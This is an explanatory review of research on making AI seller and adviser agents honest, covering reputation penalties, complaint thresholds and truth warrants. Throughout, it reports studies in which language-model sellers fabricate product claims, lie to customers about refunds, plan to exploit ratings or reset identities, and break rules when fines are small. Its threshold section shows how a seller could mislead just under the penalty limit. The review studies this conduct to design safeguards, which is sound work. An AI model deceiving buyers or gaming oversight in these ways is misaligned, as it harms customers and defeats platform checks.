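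In the simulation, experts could not break the liability rule. Real customers have to prove that a seller failed them, which Erlei and Meub note is often difficult or impossible with expert services. The simulation shows that guaranteed results can make these markets work, but it doesn't show how to enforce the guarantee, whether in court or through a warrant that a seller forfeits when a challenger proves the seller's claim false.

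The experts' instructions affected honesty even more. In the markets shown above, fair and efficient experts under-treated at most 6% of consumers with large problems, whether or not the experts had permanent names. But fair experts gave about a quarter of consumers with small problems a large treatment they didn't need. The expert bears the extra cost, so this can make the two sides' earnings more equal, even though it wastes money.

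Honesty cost the experts' owners money, so an owner interested only in profit would choose the self-interested instructions. In each market, the four efficient experts together lost about $60 over the 16 rounds, while consumers gained about $405. Fair experts roughly broke even with shuffled names and earned $0.93 per round with permanent ones. Self-interested experts earned $1.31 and $1.57 per round in the same two conditions.

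That changed when consumers could see the treatment. With shuffled names, fair experts then earned $0.85 per round, compared with $0.54 for self-interested experts. With permanent names, they earned $1.15, compared with $0.85. Consumers paid fair experts about twice as much as self-interested ones but still did better with them, because fair experts nearly always solved their problems.

All four experts in a market had the same instructions, however, so a fair expert never had to compete with a selfish one. Since GPT-5.1 consumers favored low prices, a selfish expert might have taken a fair one's customers by charging less. Fair sellers might avoid this by delegating their decisions to an AI agent whose objective customers can see. In an earlier experiment by Erlei, which Erlei and Meub cite, people who cared about their customers outcompeted selfish rivals this way. In a real market, buyers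 would need some assurance that the agent followed its published objective.

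## Lowering a seller's score when only complaints are visible

The GPT-5.1 buyers in Erlei and Meub's markets kept going back to sellers that had cheated them. A platform could instead punish dishonest sellers by lowering their scores so that fewer buyers choose them. But a platform rarely knows which claims are false. It can't test every jacket that a seller calls waterproof, so it has to rely on complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some complaints are mistaken.

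*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for use when only complaints are visible, called the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP), and tests it on AI sellers in a simulated market.

### From a false claim to a lower score

Each round of the market works like this:

1. An AI seller sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. It can repeat the attributes it saw, add true ones that the researchers held back, or make some up.
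2. Buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes and sellers with higher scores.
3. Some misled buyers complain, and so do a few satisfied ones, by mistake.
4. The platform sees only the seller's complaint rate. It uses this to update the seller's score, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the seller as a rating of up to five stars.
5. The new score affects how many buyers the seller attracts in the next round.

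If H is the share of a seller's buyers who have been misled, the expected complaint rate is

D = p_det × H + p_false × (1 − H)

Here p_det is the probability that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the probability that a satisfied buyer does. If these are 60% and 5%, an honest seller has a complaint rate of 5%, and a seller that misleads half its buyers has a rate of 32.5%. The platform never observes H, but the higher rate is good evidence of a problem.

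### The penalty rule

The simplest penalty would lower a score in proportion to complaints. This hurts honest sellers, because they keep receiving some complaints by mistake. In the model, a score recovers a fixed fraction of its distance from 1 each round. If that fraction is 20% and the penalty equals the complaint rate, the score of an honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints settles at 0.75. Tripling the penalty to deter liars would lower the honest seller's score to 0.25.

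CARP instead subtracts

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

In this rule, r is the seller's current score and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ (tau) is the complaint rate that the platform ignores, so a seller below it loses nothing. The slope λ (lambda) determines how much more a highly rated seller loses for the same complaint rate. Yang and colleagues arrive at a λ of about 3.6 and a τ of about 0.075. With c set to 1 for illustration, the penalties are:

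| Complaint rate | Score before | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | any | below the threshold | 0 |
| 0.275 | 0.9 | 4.24 × 0.2 | 0.848 |
| 0.275 | 0.3 | 2.08 × 0.2 | 0.416 |

One bad round would lower the first of the two penalised sellers from four and a half stars to about a quarter of a star, before any recovery. A real platform would probably choose a smaller c.

Trusted sellers lose more because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers' claims less, so the same complaint rate implies more deception. They calculate λ by dividing the probability that a misled buyer complains about a seller with a score of 0 by the same probability for a seller with a score of 1, then subtracting 1. A λ of 3.6 means that misled buyers complain 4.6 times as often about the lowest-rated sellers as about the highest-rated ones. This ratio is an assumption, and a platform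 could measure it only by auditing some sales to find out which buyers were misled.

A customer-service test called KnownLieBench gives a smaller ratio. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), simulated customers caught about 72% of lies when they began with low trust in the agent and 32% when they began with high trust. Those rates would put λ at about 1.25, but they are weak evidence about real buyers because the researchers designed the trusting customers to check less.

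The slope also corrects for trust only partly, because the threshold offsets some of the correction. Suppose two sellers, with scores of 0.3 and 0.9, each mislead half their buyers. Misled buyers complain about the first seller 46% of the time and about the second 18%, roughly the decline that a λ of 3.6 implies. Across all buyers, the complaint rates are 0.255 and 0.115, which lead to penalties of 0.37 and 0.17. Without the slope, the penalties would be 0.18 and 0.04. Yang and colleagues say that the slope removes the trusted seller's advantage, but that seller still receives a smaller penalty for the same deception.

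### Finding the rate of mistaken complaints

The threshold should be slightly above honest sellers' complaint rate. In Yang and colleagues' base case, that rate is 5%, and τ adds a margin of half that rate.

A margin of this size protects large sellers much better than small ones. An honest seller with 20 sales in a round has about a 26% chance of getting two or more mistaken complaints, a complaint rate of at least 10%. If its score is 0.9 and c is 1, two complaints would lower its score by 0.106, or about half a star. An honest seller with 1,000 sales would almost never cross the threshold. A platform could correct this by using a wider margin for small sellers or by pooling several rounds.

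The platform also has to find out the honest rate. Yang and colleagues propose taking a figure near the bottom of all sellers' complaint rates, because they expect honest sellers to cluster there. They say this works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. But their AI sellers fabricate heavily when they compete. If almost everyone lies and the lowest complaint rates are around 20%, the same margin gives a threshold of 30%, and the seller at 27.5% in the table above would lose nothing. A platform in such a market would need another way to learn the honest rate, such as selling some products whose descriptions it has checked itself.

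### Telling sellers to be honest

Yang and colleagues built their markets from 793,678 products in the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. In the main experiments, 30 sellers competed for five or six rounds, and the researchers repeated this with 30 different draws of the market. Four models, all much less capable than current ones, played the sellers: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

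The researchers measured fabrication as the share of a seller's added claims that the product's catalogue record did not support. Fabrication was negligible when sellers offered distinctive products and rose sharply when many sellers offered nearly identical ones. The experiments focus mainly on sellers with nearly identical products.

When sellers under competitive pressure were told to list only attributes that the product really had, fabrication rates were still 63% to 80%. A later test compared six wordings of an honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict prohibition and an ethical appeal. When sellers were also told to win, rates ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82% to 99% with no honesty instruction. The most effective wording was a warning that misled buyers complain and that the seller's reputation then falls. With this warning, the rate fell to 43% for Gemini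 and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, but was still 72% for Llama and 81% for Gemma.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that asking for honesty fails is too strong, because the sellers had contradictory orders. In one version of the competitive pressure, their "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness. The other version ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to mean the honesty instruction. So the experiment shows that sellers often disregard a request for honesty when they are also directly ordered to win, and some owners will no doubt give both instructions.

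Models differ widely in how often they lie when they have a motive to but have not been told to. KnownLieBench first confirms that a model knows a customer is owed something, such as a refund, and then gives it a business reason to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B lied in about 29% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 12%. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53%. The task differs from writing product listings, but the spread suggests that Yang and colleagues' fabrication rates may be a poor guide to a market run on other models.

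### A penalty imposed and a penalty acted on

CARP's penalty alone barely changed what the sellers wrote. They could see their scores, their sales and their own notes from earlier rounds, and their instructions said that sales depended on reputation. Nobody told them that fabrication lowered their reputation, and they did not seem to infer it.

Fabrication fell only when a drop in the score also triggered a written note, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC. To separate the effect of the note from the effect of the penalty, they compared four conditions:

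| Condition | Effect of complaints on the score | Extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Free lying | None | None |
| Free lying with a neutral note | None | Advice to review the listing's wording and organisation |
| Penalty with a neutral note | CARP lowers it | The same advice |
| Penalty with SPARC | CARP lowers it | A note about the fall in score and sales |

The neutral notes arrived in the same rounds as SPARC and were about the same length. Adding a neutral note changed the fabrication rate by at most four percentage points, and adding the penalty to the neutral note barely changed it. With both SPARC and the penalty, the rate was lower than with a neutral note and no penalty by 57 points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two models that fabricated most. For the other two models, it was 17 and 34 points lower.

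These reductions come from a version of SPARC in which a note stayed in the seller's instructions after the seller's score had fallen. In another version, the note appeared only in the round after a fall, and sellers went back to fabricating when their scores recovered. The lasting note kept fabrication steady at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty. They point out that SPARC never mentions honesty or fabrication and appears only after a real loss. But the seller has little to work out for itself, because the note attributes the loss to whatever the seller last changed and includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round." The lasting version includes an instruction not to bring the change back. A seller that obeys may be protecting its sales or just following an instruction.

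The experiment doesn't test sellers that receive SPARC without a penalty having lowered their scores, which is the condition that would best separate these explanations. If those sellers still removed their false claims, the penalty would matter mainly as a trigger for the note. Another useful test would give the note to honest sellers after a run of mistaken complaints. A seller that had just added a true claim might remove it, since the note doesn't distinguish true changes from false ones.

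The sellers' stated reasoning doesn't settle the matter. With SPARC and the penalty, sellers blamed a fall in score or sales on a claim they had added in 62% to 80% of their explanations, and they almost never did so under free lying. But they had just received SPARC's instruction to make that connection. The researchers also counted an explanation as "compliance" only if the seller cited a rule about honesty, so obeying the order to reverse a change did not qualify.

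The same analysis included sellers whose instructions said in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower score and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, these sellers also gave the right explanation in 27% to 69% of cases, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. With SPARC, the fabrication rate was 6% to 31%. So for these models, a specific instruction given after a loss worked better than a general explanation given in advance.

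A platform could send such a note with each lower score, and an owner could add one to the agent's instructions. An owner who is losing sales to the penalty has good reason to add one, unless lying still earns them more.

### How other agents respond to penalties

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that competent agents pursue goals, so liability, asset seizure and reputational damage will all change their behavior. Experimental results are more mixed and depend a lot on how the agent learns about the penalty.

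*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to be certified, and the cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Given only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Gemini appears to have treated the small fine as a price worth paying. Five of the 12 models complied every time even when the fine was small.

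News of someone else's punishment had the opposite effect. With a softer wording of the rule and a small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. This rose to 92% when it was told that a peer company had been fined. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials, but the difference is too large to be chance. A marketplace could try telling sellers when it penalises a competitor for false claims.

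Two other studies found weaker responses. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models responded to incentives built into the structure of a bargaining or committee task, but not to incentives merely stated in the instructions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish others. Punishment supports cooperation among people, but it did not increase cooperation among AI agents at any model size tested.

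Owners can also change the model itself. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) steered a sales agent towards honesty by adjusting its internal computations. This gave a better balance of honesty and sales than changing its instructions, though more honesty still generally meant fewer sales. KnownLieBench found that fine-tuning models on honest conversations reduced their lying under commercial pressure. If a reputation penalty leads owners to make such changes, it can work even on agents that ignore their own scores.

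### Protecting buyers from sellers that keep lying

A penalty can also protect buyers even if the seller's behavior doesn't change. If customers avoid a seller with a lower score, fewer people see the false claims. This happens in Yang and colleagues' market because they programmed demand to fall with reputation. It is less certain among real buyers, since Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings had no measurable effect on what eBay buyers would pay a new seller.

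Yang and colleagues compared CARP with several other ways to turn complaints into a score. The best known is the Beta reputation rule, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based on a standard statistical method for estimating a probability. With g good outcomes and b bad ones, the score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one has a score of 0.8. Because every outcome counts equally, a recent change in a seller's behavior can have little effect on the score if the seller has a long clean record. Ten bad outcomes in a row lower the score of a seller with 98 good ones only from 0.99 to 0.90, but lower the score of a seller with eight good ones from 0.90 to 0.45.

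ElSalamouny (2009) notes that the Beta model assumes a fixed probability of good behaviour, which suits a machine with a constant failure rate better than a seller who can decide to cheat. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of them with good ratings built up partly through honest sales. Their paper includes an optional forgetting factor, which gives older outcomes less weight. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, the score of the seller with 98 good outcomes falls from 0.92 to 0.37 after ten bad ones. A seller can then recover just as quickly, which makes it possible to alternate between good and bad conduct. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this as strategic oscillation.

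Yang and colleagues used the Beta rule without forgetting. The table shows how much of their normal sales honest sellers kept under each rule.

| Rule | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|
| CARP | 100% |
| Beta rule | 96% |
| Average weighted towards recent complaints | 96% |
| Penalty once excess complaints build up past a limit | 96% |
| Flat penalty | 91% |
| CARP without the threshold | 89% |

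The last row shows how much CARP depends on its threshold. The 100% in the first row follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers set the threshold above the rate of mistaken complaints they had put into the simulation. A platform that misjudged this rate, or whose sellers faced organised false complaints from rivals, would do worse.

CARP also had the best result for all four models, measured by adding the share of buyers who were misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost. But the dishonest sellers in this comparison received SPARC under every rule, so the result doesn't show how well CARP alone would protect buyers from sellers that ignore their scores.

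### Exploiting the threshold

A seller that knows small complaint rates go unpunished can try to lie just enough to stay below the threshold. Yang and colleagues told their AI sellers to do this, without revealing the threshold. The sellers lied far too often, with fabrication rates of 47% to 77%, and their scores collapsed under CARP, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. The Beta rule and the weighted average limited the damage about as well, so this test gives no reason to prefer CARP to them.

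A more skilful seller would mislead fewer people but keep its score. It would choose H so that its complaint rate exactly equalled τ, which gives

H = (τ − p_false) / (p_det − p_false)

If 5% of buyers who weren't misled complain by mistake and the threshold is 7.5%, such a seller could mislead about 4.5% of its buyers without penalty when 60% of misled buyers complain. It could mislead 10% if only 30% of misled buyers complained, and 25% if only 15% did. Newer models might find the right level more easily than the four that Yang and colleagues tested. The researchers also leave colluding sellers, buyers who learn from experience and live marketplaces to future work.

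### When complaints carry no information

If only 7.5% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead every buyer without crossing the threshold. CARP assumes that buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with the lowest score as about one with a perfect score. Under that assumption, a seller with a perfect score could mislead every buyer unpunished unless more than 34.5% of them would have complained about a seller with the lowest score.

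Real complaint rates may not be far above that. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found, using surveys of American fraud victims, that they complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of instances. Only some of those complaints would reach a marketplace. Research by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, described in Chicago Booth Review (2015), found that eBay buyers who had a bad experience tended to leave the site without reporting it, so the sellers' reputations did not suffer.

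Fraud victims who answer such a survey know that someone deceived them. Yang and colleagues intend CARP for credence goods, with false claims such as "organic" and "clinically tested". Someone who buys ordinary tomatoes labelled organic will probably never find out, and so has no more reason to complain than someone who bought real ones. In that case p_det equals p_false, and the seller's complaint rate stays at 5% however much it lies. Lowering the threshold would only punish honest sellers, so the platform would have to get the tomatoes tested.

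## Making sellers stake money on their claims

A platform that can't tell organic tomatoes from ordinary ones needs somebody to pay for a test. A warrant is a way to get the money from the seller. It is a deposit attached to one specific claim, and it works like this:

1. The seller makes a claim, such as "organic", and may deposit money behind it. Sellers can also make claims without a warrant.
2. Buyers see which claims carry a warrant.
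3. A buyer who thinks a warranted claim is false can pay a fee to challenge it.
4. A judge decides. If the claim is false, the challenger gets the deposit. If it is true, the seller keeps the deposit and the challenger loses the fee.

The idea comes from work on false advertisements and fake news. Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal*, wanted independent fact-checkers, or perhaps a panel of randomly chosen Fox and CNN viewers, to judge disputed advertisements. The challenger's fee would pay for the check. A warrant puts the burden of dealing with misinformation on the author of a claim. Van Alstyne (2023), in *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem*, argued that most remedies instead put it on audiences and platforms, which usually know less about the claim than its author does.

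### Why honest sellers can afford it

Honest sellers get their deposits back, so a warrant costs them little, while dishonest sellers risk losing theirs. If only honest sellers find warrants worthwhile, buyers can identify them by their warrants. Lei and colleagues, who credit this argument to Van Alstyne, built it into a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin.

In this market, a high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8. A low-quality product costs $2 to make and sells for $3, or for $8 if the seller passes it off as high quality. A high-quality product is worth $12 to buyers, and a low-quality one is worth $4. A seller who claims high quality must deposit $8, and a challenge costs $1.

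| What happens | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller honestly sells high quality | $4 | $4 |
| Seller honestly sells low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Seller passes off low quality as high and keeps any deposit | $6 | −$4 |
| Seller does so with a warrant, and the buyer's challenge succeeds | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers successfully challenge a share p of the lies that sellers have warranted, each of these lies earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so lying earns less when p is above 25%, the threshold in the paper's appendix.

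That threshold compares one counterfeit with one genuine product, but a counterfeit costs half as much to make. A seller with $4 can make one genuine product and earn $4, or make two counterfeits and earn 12 − 16p. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin could spend only $18 per round on production, and buyers bought everything on offer. Under those conditions, counterfeiting earns more than making genuine products until p reaches 50%.

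A cheated buyer has a good reason to challenge, because challenging turns her $4 loss into a $3 gain. Even a buyer who isn't sure should challenge if she thinks the claim has more than a one in eight chance of being false.

A seller can still lie without a warrant, so warrants prevent lying only if buyers refuse to pay the high price for unwarranted claims. A liar must then either post a deposit and lose it or make a product that nobody buys. If buyers ignore warrants, the liar can skip the deposit and keep the full $6.

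### Warrants in a market of GPT-4o agents

Lei and colleagues ran markets with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, for ten rounds. In some markets, buyers could only rate sellers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In others, sellers could also offer warrants. The table shows averages per market over five runs of each kind.

| | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
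| Genuine high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The fall in counterfeit sales is probably not due to chance, even with so few runs (a t-test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.03). But the deposits are hard to credit for it, because sellers apparently never lost one. The profit in the right-hand column is exactly what sellers would make if all 14 counterfeits earned the full $6. Buyers' gains also match their purchases exactly, with no adjustment for deposits won or challenge fees paid. Buyers therefore never made a challenge, unless the published totals leave challenges out.

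Sellers also had no need to put a warrant on a lie, since unwarranted products always sold. Lei and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a rational seller would have lied without attaching a warrant. Their results don't show how many listings had a warrant.

The sellers may have been responding to their instructions. Sellers in markets with warrants read that an honest seller keeps all its profit and that a liar can lose its deposit, while sellers in the other markets read nothing comparable. Yang and colleagues found that their reputation penalty reduced fabrication only when a written note accompanied it, and the instructions may similarly explain much of the warrants' effect. Lei and colleagues could test this by warning sellers about false claims in a market without warrants.

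Most of the extra earnings came from sellers making more genuine high-quality products, not from reduced cheating. Sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets under ratings alone and 92% with warrants, although everything they made would have sold in either market. Of the buyers' $709 improvement, $594 came from the additional genuine high-quality products and only $127 from the drop in counterfeits. (These sum to $12 more than the total because honest low-quality sales fell slightly.) It isn't clear why sellers produced less under ratings alone, but part of the reason may be that a seller who restarted under a new name could not list any products that round.

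Cheating under ratings alone also varied greatly between sets of runs. In a separate set of five runs, sellers listed an average of 131.6 counterfeits. In another set, sellers could message each other, and the researchers opened the discussion with bad financial news. The table gives counterfeit sales per market in those runs.

| News given to sellers | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
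| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment they cannot afford | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors cutting prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Warrants nearly eliminated counterfeits in the first two cases but barely reduced them in the price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants by reducing profit margins. But the news didn't change anyone's margins, because the platform fixed all prices and the competitors' price cuts existed only in the message. The price-war results also varied so much between runs that they can't rule out a substantial effect of warrants.

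In these runs, sellers could talk to each other and had bad news to discuss. Those under ratings alone sold about four-fifths fewer counterfeits than in the main experiment, so something about these new conditions reduced cheating more than warrants had.

### What the sellers said they would do

In every round of the ratings-only markets, Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers whether they would exploit ratings in five ways. Every seller always said it would sell low quality in a final round. Sellers chose to restart under a new name after bad reviews in 63% of answers, and to sell low quality at the start, while buyers knew nothing about them, in 43%. They were less willing to cut prices to build up a reputation quickly (23%) or to cheat while ratings were delayed (16%).

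These answers are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. For the question about the final round, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputations would disappear with it. In the question about restarting, every seller was told that its past fraud had earned it many negative reviews, whether or not this was true. Sellers actually restarted in about 11 of the 100 decisions per market.

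The sellers also didn't cheat on a large scale at the end. In the main ratings-only runs, the ten sellers together made about 10 to 13 low-quality products out of a possible 90 in every round after the first, including the last. GPT-4o seems to recognise that ratings lose their effect when a market is about to close, but it rarely acted on this. Newer models may be better at exploiting the final rounds, and quicker to notice that a lie without a warrant can't cost them a deposit.

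### Human buyers

An earlier experiment used human buyers. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that staked claims limited deceptive selling in a market with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in the earlier experiment as language models.

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same four researchers, describes an experiment of the same size, possibly the same one. Its sellers, however, were bots that followed fixed scripts. One always cheated, one was always honest, and another sold good products until the second-last round, then switched to bad ones. If this is the same experiment, it shows how people respond to warrants but not whether warrants make AI sellers more honest.

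Each buyer played up to seven rounds and could buy up to three of the seven products offered in each round. Half the buyers saw only ratings, and half also saw warrants. In the market with warrants, warranted products were about 31 percentage points more likely to sell than unwarranted ones. This gap combines a gain of about 12 points for warranted products and a loss of about 19 points for unwarranted ones, both compared with products in the ratings-only market.

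The working paper describes warrants as nearly twice as effective as ratings at increasing sales. That ratio depends on the units used for ratings, because it compares the effect of having a warrant with the effect of a one-unit change in ratings. Warranted products also made their first sale about three rounds earlier than unwarranted ones in the same market. This result is more useful for new sellers, who can post a deposit before they have a record to show buyers.

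Warranted products cost $12 instead of $10, and buyers had no extra money to spend, so total sales were 11.4% lower with warrants and buyers as a group ended up with less value. Some buyers also challenged true claims, apparently hoping to win the deposit, and lost their fees. The researchers report fewer false claims in the market with warrants, but a note in the draft says that this result still needs statistical testing.

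### Warranted headlines

*Truth Warrants* (Nichols, 2025) provides better evidence about how people use warrants. It reports three preregistered experiments on news headlines, with 5,277 participants in all. In the first, 1,490 social media users decided whether to share each of 20 headlines. They earned 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not the headline was true, much as social media rewards posts that attract attention.

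One group could only choose whether to share each headline. A second could also mark a headline as true at no cost. A third could warrant it, which earned another 10 cents if the headline was true and cost 10 cents if it was false. For every false headline shared, the first group shared 0.78 true ones, the second 1.00 and the third 1.64. The third group shared 24 percentage points more of the true headlines than the first group did, and 8 points fewer of the false ones. The free endorsement increased sharing of true headlines but had no measurable effect on sharing of false ones.

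Warrants also seemed to affect claims people chose not to warrant. People in the third group shared fewer false but interesting headlines without a warrant than people in the second, although both groups earned the same for sharing them. This suggests that the chance to stake money made them think more about accuracy in general. GPT-4o sellers may have reacted similarly, which would help explain why they cheated less even though unwarranted lies carried no penalty.

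The 10-cent reward probably makes these results more favourable than a real warrant would. An honest seller normally gets only its deposit back, so it gains from a warrant only if buyers respond to it. The comparison group was also already earning money for sharing interesting falsehoods. Another experiment, with 1,784 people, included a group that received no payments. People with warrants, who also earned money for interesting headlines, shared 27 points more of the true headlines than this unpaid group, but also 16 points more of the false ones.

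In the remaining experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. Learning that somebody had staked money on a true headline raised its average rating from 5.05 to 5.41, but it also raised the ratings of false headlines from about 2.1 to 2.4. A lie backed by money can therefore do more harm than an ordinary one, at least until somebody challenges it. Nobody challenged anything in Nichols's experiments, because he had classified the headlines as true or false in advance.

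### Judges, deposits and the cost of a test

Real judges make mistakes, whereas TruthMarketTwin and the working paper's experiment settled every dispute correctly. Suppose judges sometimes take an honest seller's deposit, and that this happens to a share f of honest warranted sales. With TruthMarketTwin's numbers, an honest sale then earns 4 − 8f and a lie earns 6 − 8p, so honesty pays when

8 × (p − f) ≥ 2

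If 35% of liars and 15% of honest sellers lose their deposits, the 20-point gap is too small and lying is still profitable. A larger deposit can deter lying, but honest sellers then lose more when judges make mistakes. Even with perfect judges, if buyers successfully challenge only one lie in 20, the deposit has to be at least $40, or five times the price of the product, to deter lying.

Large deposits are hard on honest sellers with little capital. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert, who suggest giving challengers a fixed period, for example a year. A seller that makes 1,000 sales a month, with a $4 profit and an $8 deposit on each, would then have $96,000, or two years' profit, tied up in deposits. A one-month period would tie up only $8,000, but buyers who discovered a fault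 after that would be too late.

TruthMarketTwin seems to have avoided this problem by letting sellers promise money they didn't have. In the markets with warrants, the average seller made between three and four genuine high-quality products per round from its $18 budget. If deposits had come out of the same budget, the seller could have warranted only one of them.

Challengers need an incentive too. Arbel and Gilbert suggest charging them a fee of less than 10% of the deposit, with a minimum, to deter groundless challenges without discouraging good ones. The deposit must also be large enough to justify paying for evidence. Nobody would spend $200 on a laboratory test of tomatoes to win an $8 deposit. If the farm had staked $5,000 on the claim that its whole crop was organic, a test would be worthwhile for anyone who thought there was more than a 4% chance that the claim was false. Warrants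 could help with credence goods in this way, though some lies would survive because testing would stop being profitable once false claims became rare enough.

If anyone can challenge a claim, a dishonest seller can ask an accomplice to challenge it first and collect the deposit. The platform could keep part of every forfeited deposit, but this would leave less for genuine challengers.

A warrant also works only for claims that a judge can test. A laboratory could show that the watch case in El and Zou's experiment isn't silicone, but a judge would struggle to prove that its materials aren't "high-quality". Sellers might therefore respond to warrants by making vaguer claims. They could also warrant a true claim about a laptop's screen and lie about its battery without a warrant, hoping buyers would trust both claims.

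A true claim can still mislead, as when a battery lasts the advertised twelve hours only with the screen off. Van Alstyne argues in his 2023 article that misinformation does harm through the bad decisions it causes, and that true information can do harm too. A judge who considers only whether a claim is literally true will miss this harm, but asking whether the claim misled a reasonable buyer will make decisions less predictable, which increases the risk for honest sellers.

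### Could an adviser warrant an answer?

An AI adviser could stake money on an answer such as "these two medicines do not interact", but it could lose its deposit through an honest mistake. Unlike a seller, which usually knows what it is selling, an adviser often doesn't know whether its answer is true.

Suppose a warrant brings the adviser $1 in extra business, and the adviser loses $8 if the answer is wrong and somebody successfully challenges it. If this happens to every wrong answer, an adviser that is q sure of its answer can expect to earn

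1 − 8 × (1 − q)

from the warrant. This is positive only if q is above 87.5%. The warrant then works much like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. A user could infer that an adviser who won't warrant an answer has doubts about it.

Sycophancy undermines this, because people have little reason to challenge an answer that confirms what they think. Suppose users successfully challenge half of the wrong answers that contradict them, but only one in ten of those that agree with them. The adviser then profits on average from warranting an answer that contradicts the user only if it is at least 75% sure of the answer. But it profits on average from warranting any answer that agrees with the user, even one it knows is false, because the expected loss on a false answer is only $0.80. If users respond as Nichols's readers did, the warrant will also make the flattery more convincing.

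Somebody other than the user would have to check the agreeable answers. With these numbers, warranting known falsehoods becomes unprofitable once the seller loses its deposit on more than one in eight of them. Rival advisers might check the answers for the reward, but they would need to see the user's private conversations. An auditor who sampled answers at random could keep those conversations confidential, but somebody would have to pay the auditor.

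Much flattery, such as telling someone that her business plan is exciting, contains no factual claim that an adviser could stake money on. An AI adviser could stake money on the plan's factual assumptions, for example that no competitor already sells the product, but it could also praise the plan without addressing them.

None of the experiments on warrants involved advice to a user with a mistaken belief. Nichols found no clear evidence that people preferred to warrant headlines that suited their own politics (p = 0.053 in one experiment and 0.916 in another), but the participants had no audience to please. A more direct test would let AI advisers warrant answers to users who have stated a wrong belief. It would compare markets where only the user can challenge with markets where an auditor also checks answers at random.

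## Abandoning a bad record and starting again

A seller can escape a bad score through an identity reset, which means abandoning its old name and starting again under a new one, but a reset does not recover a forfeited deposit. The GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' market often chose to reset when asked.

### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; final journal version 2001) analyzes the harm that free name changes do to everyone else. In its model, people meet in random pairs, and each person either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name. In each round, some participants leave for good and the same number of newcomers replace them.

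When names are permanent, a simple rule keeps nearly everyone honest: each person cooperates with everyone, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous round. The rule fails if people can change names freely, because a person can cheat, gain the extra point and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

To prevent this, newcomers have to be worse off than people with established names. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues": established participants sometimes cheat them, and they put up with it. Suppose one participant in ten leaves each round. Somebody who cheats gains 1 point now and has a 90% chance of still being around in the next round, when she will be a newcomer. In a round when established participants collect dues, being a newcomer costs her 1.9 points on average. (She is 2 points worse off if she meets an established participant,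 and 1 point worse off if she meets another newcomer, whom she could otherwise have cheated herself.) If they collect dues in a share s of rounds, cheating stops paying when

0.9 × 1.9 × s ≥ 1

so they have to collect dues in about 58% of rounds. This lowers average earnings by about 5%. Honest newcomers bear the cost when they arrive, though they recover part of it later by collecting dues themselves.

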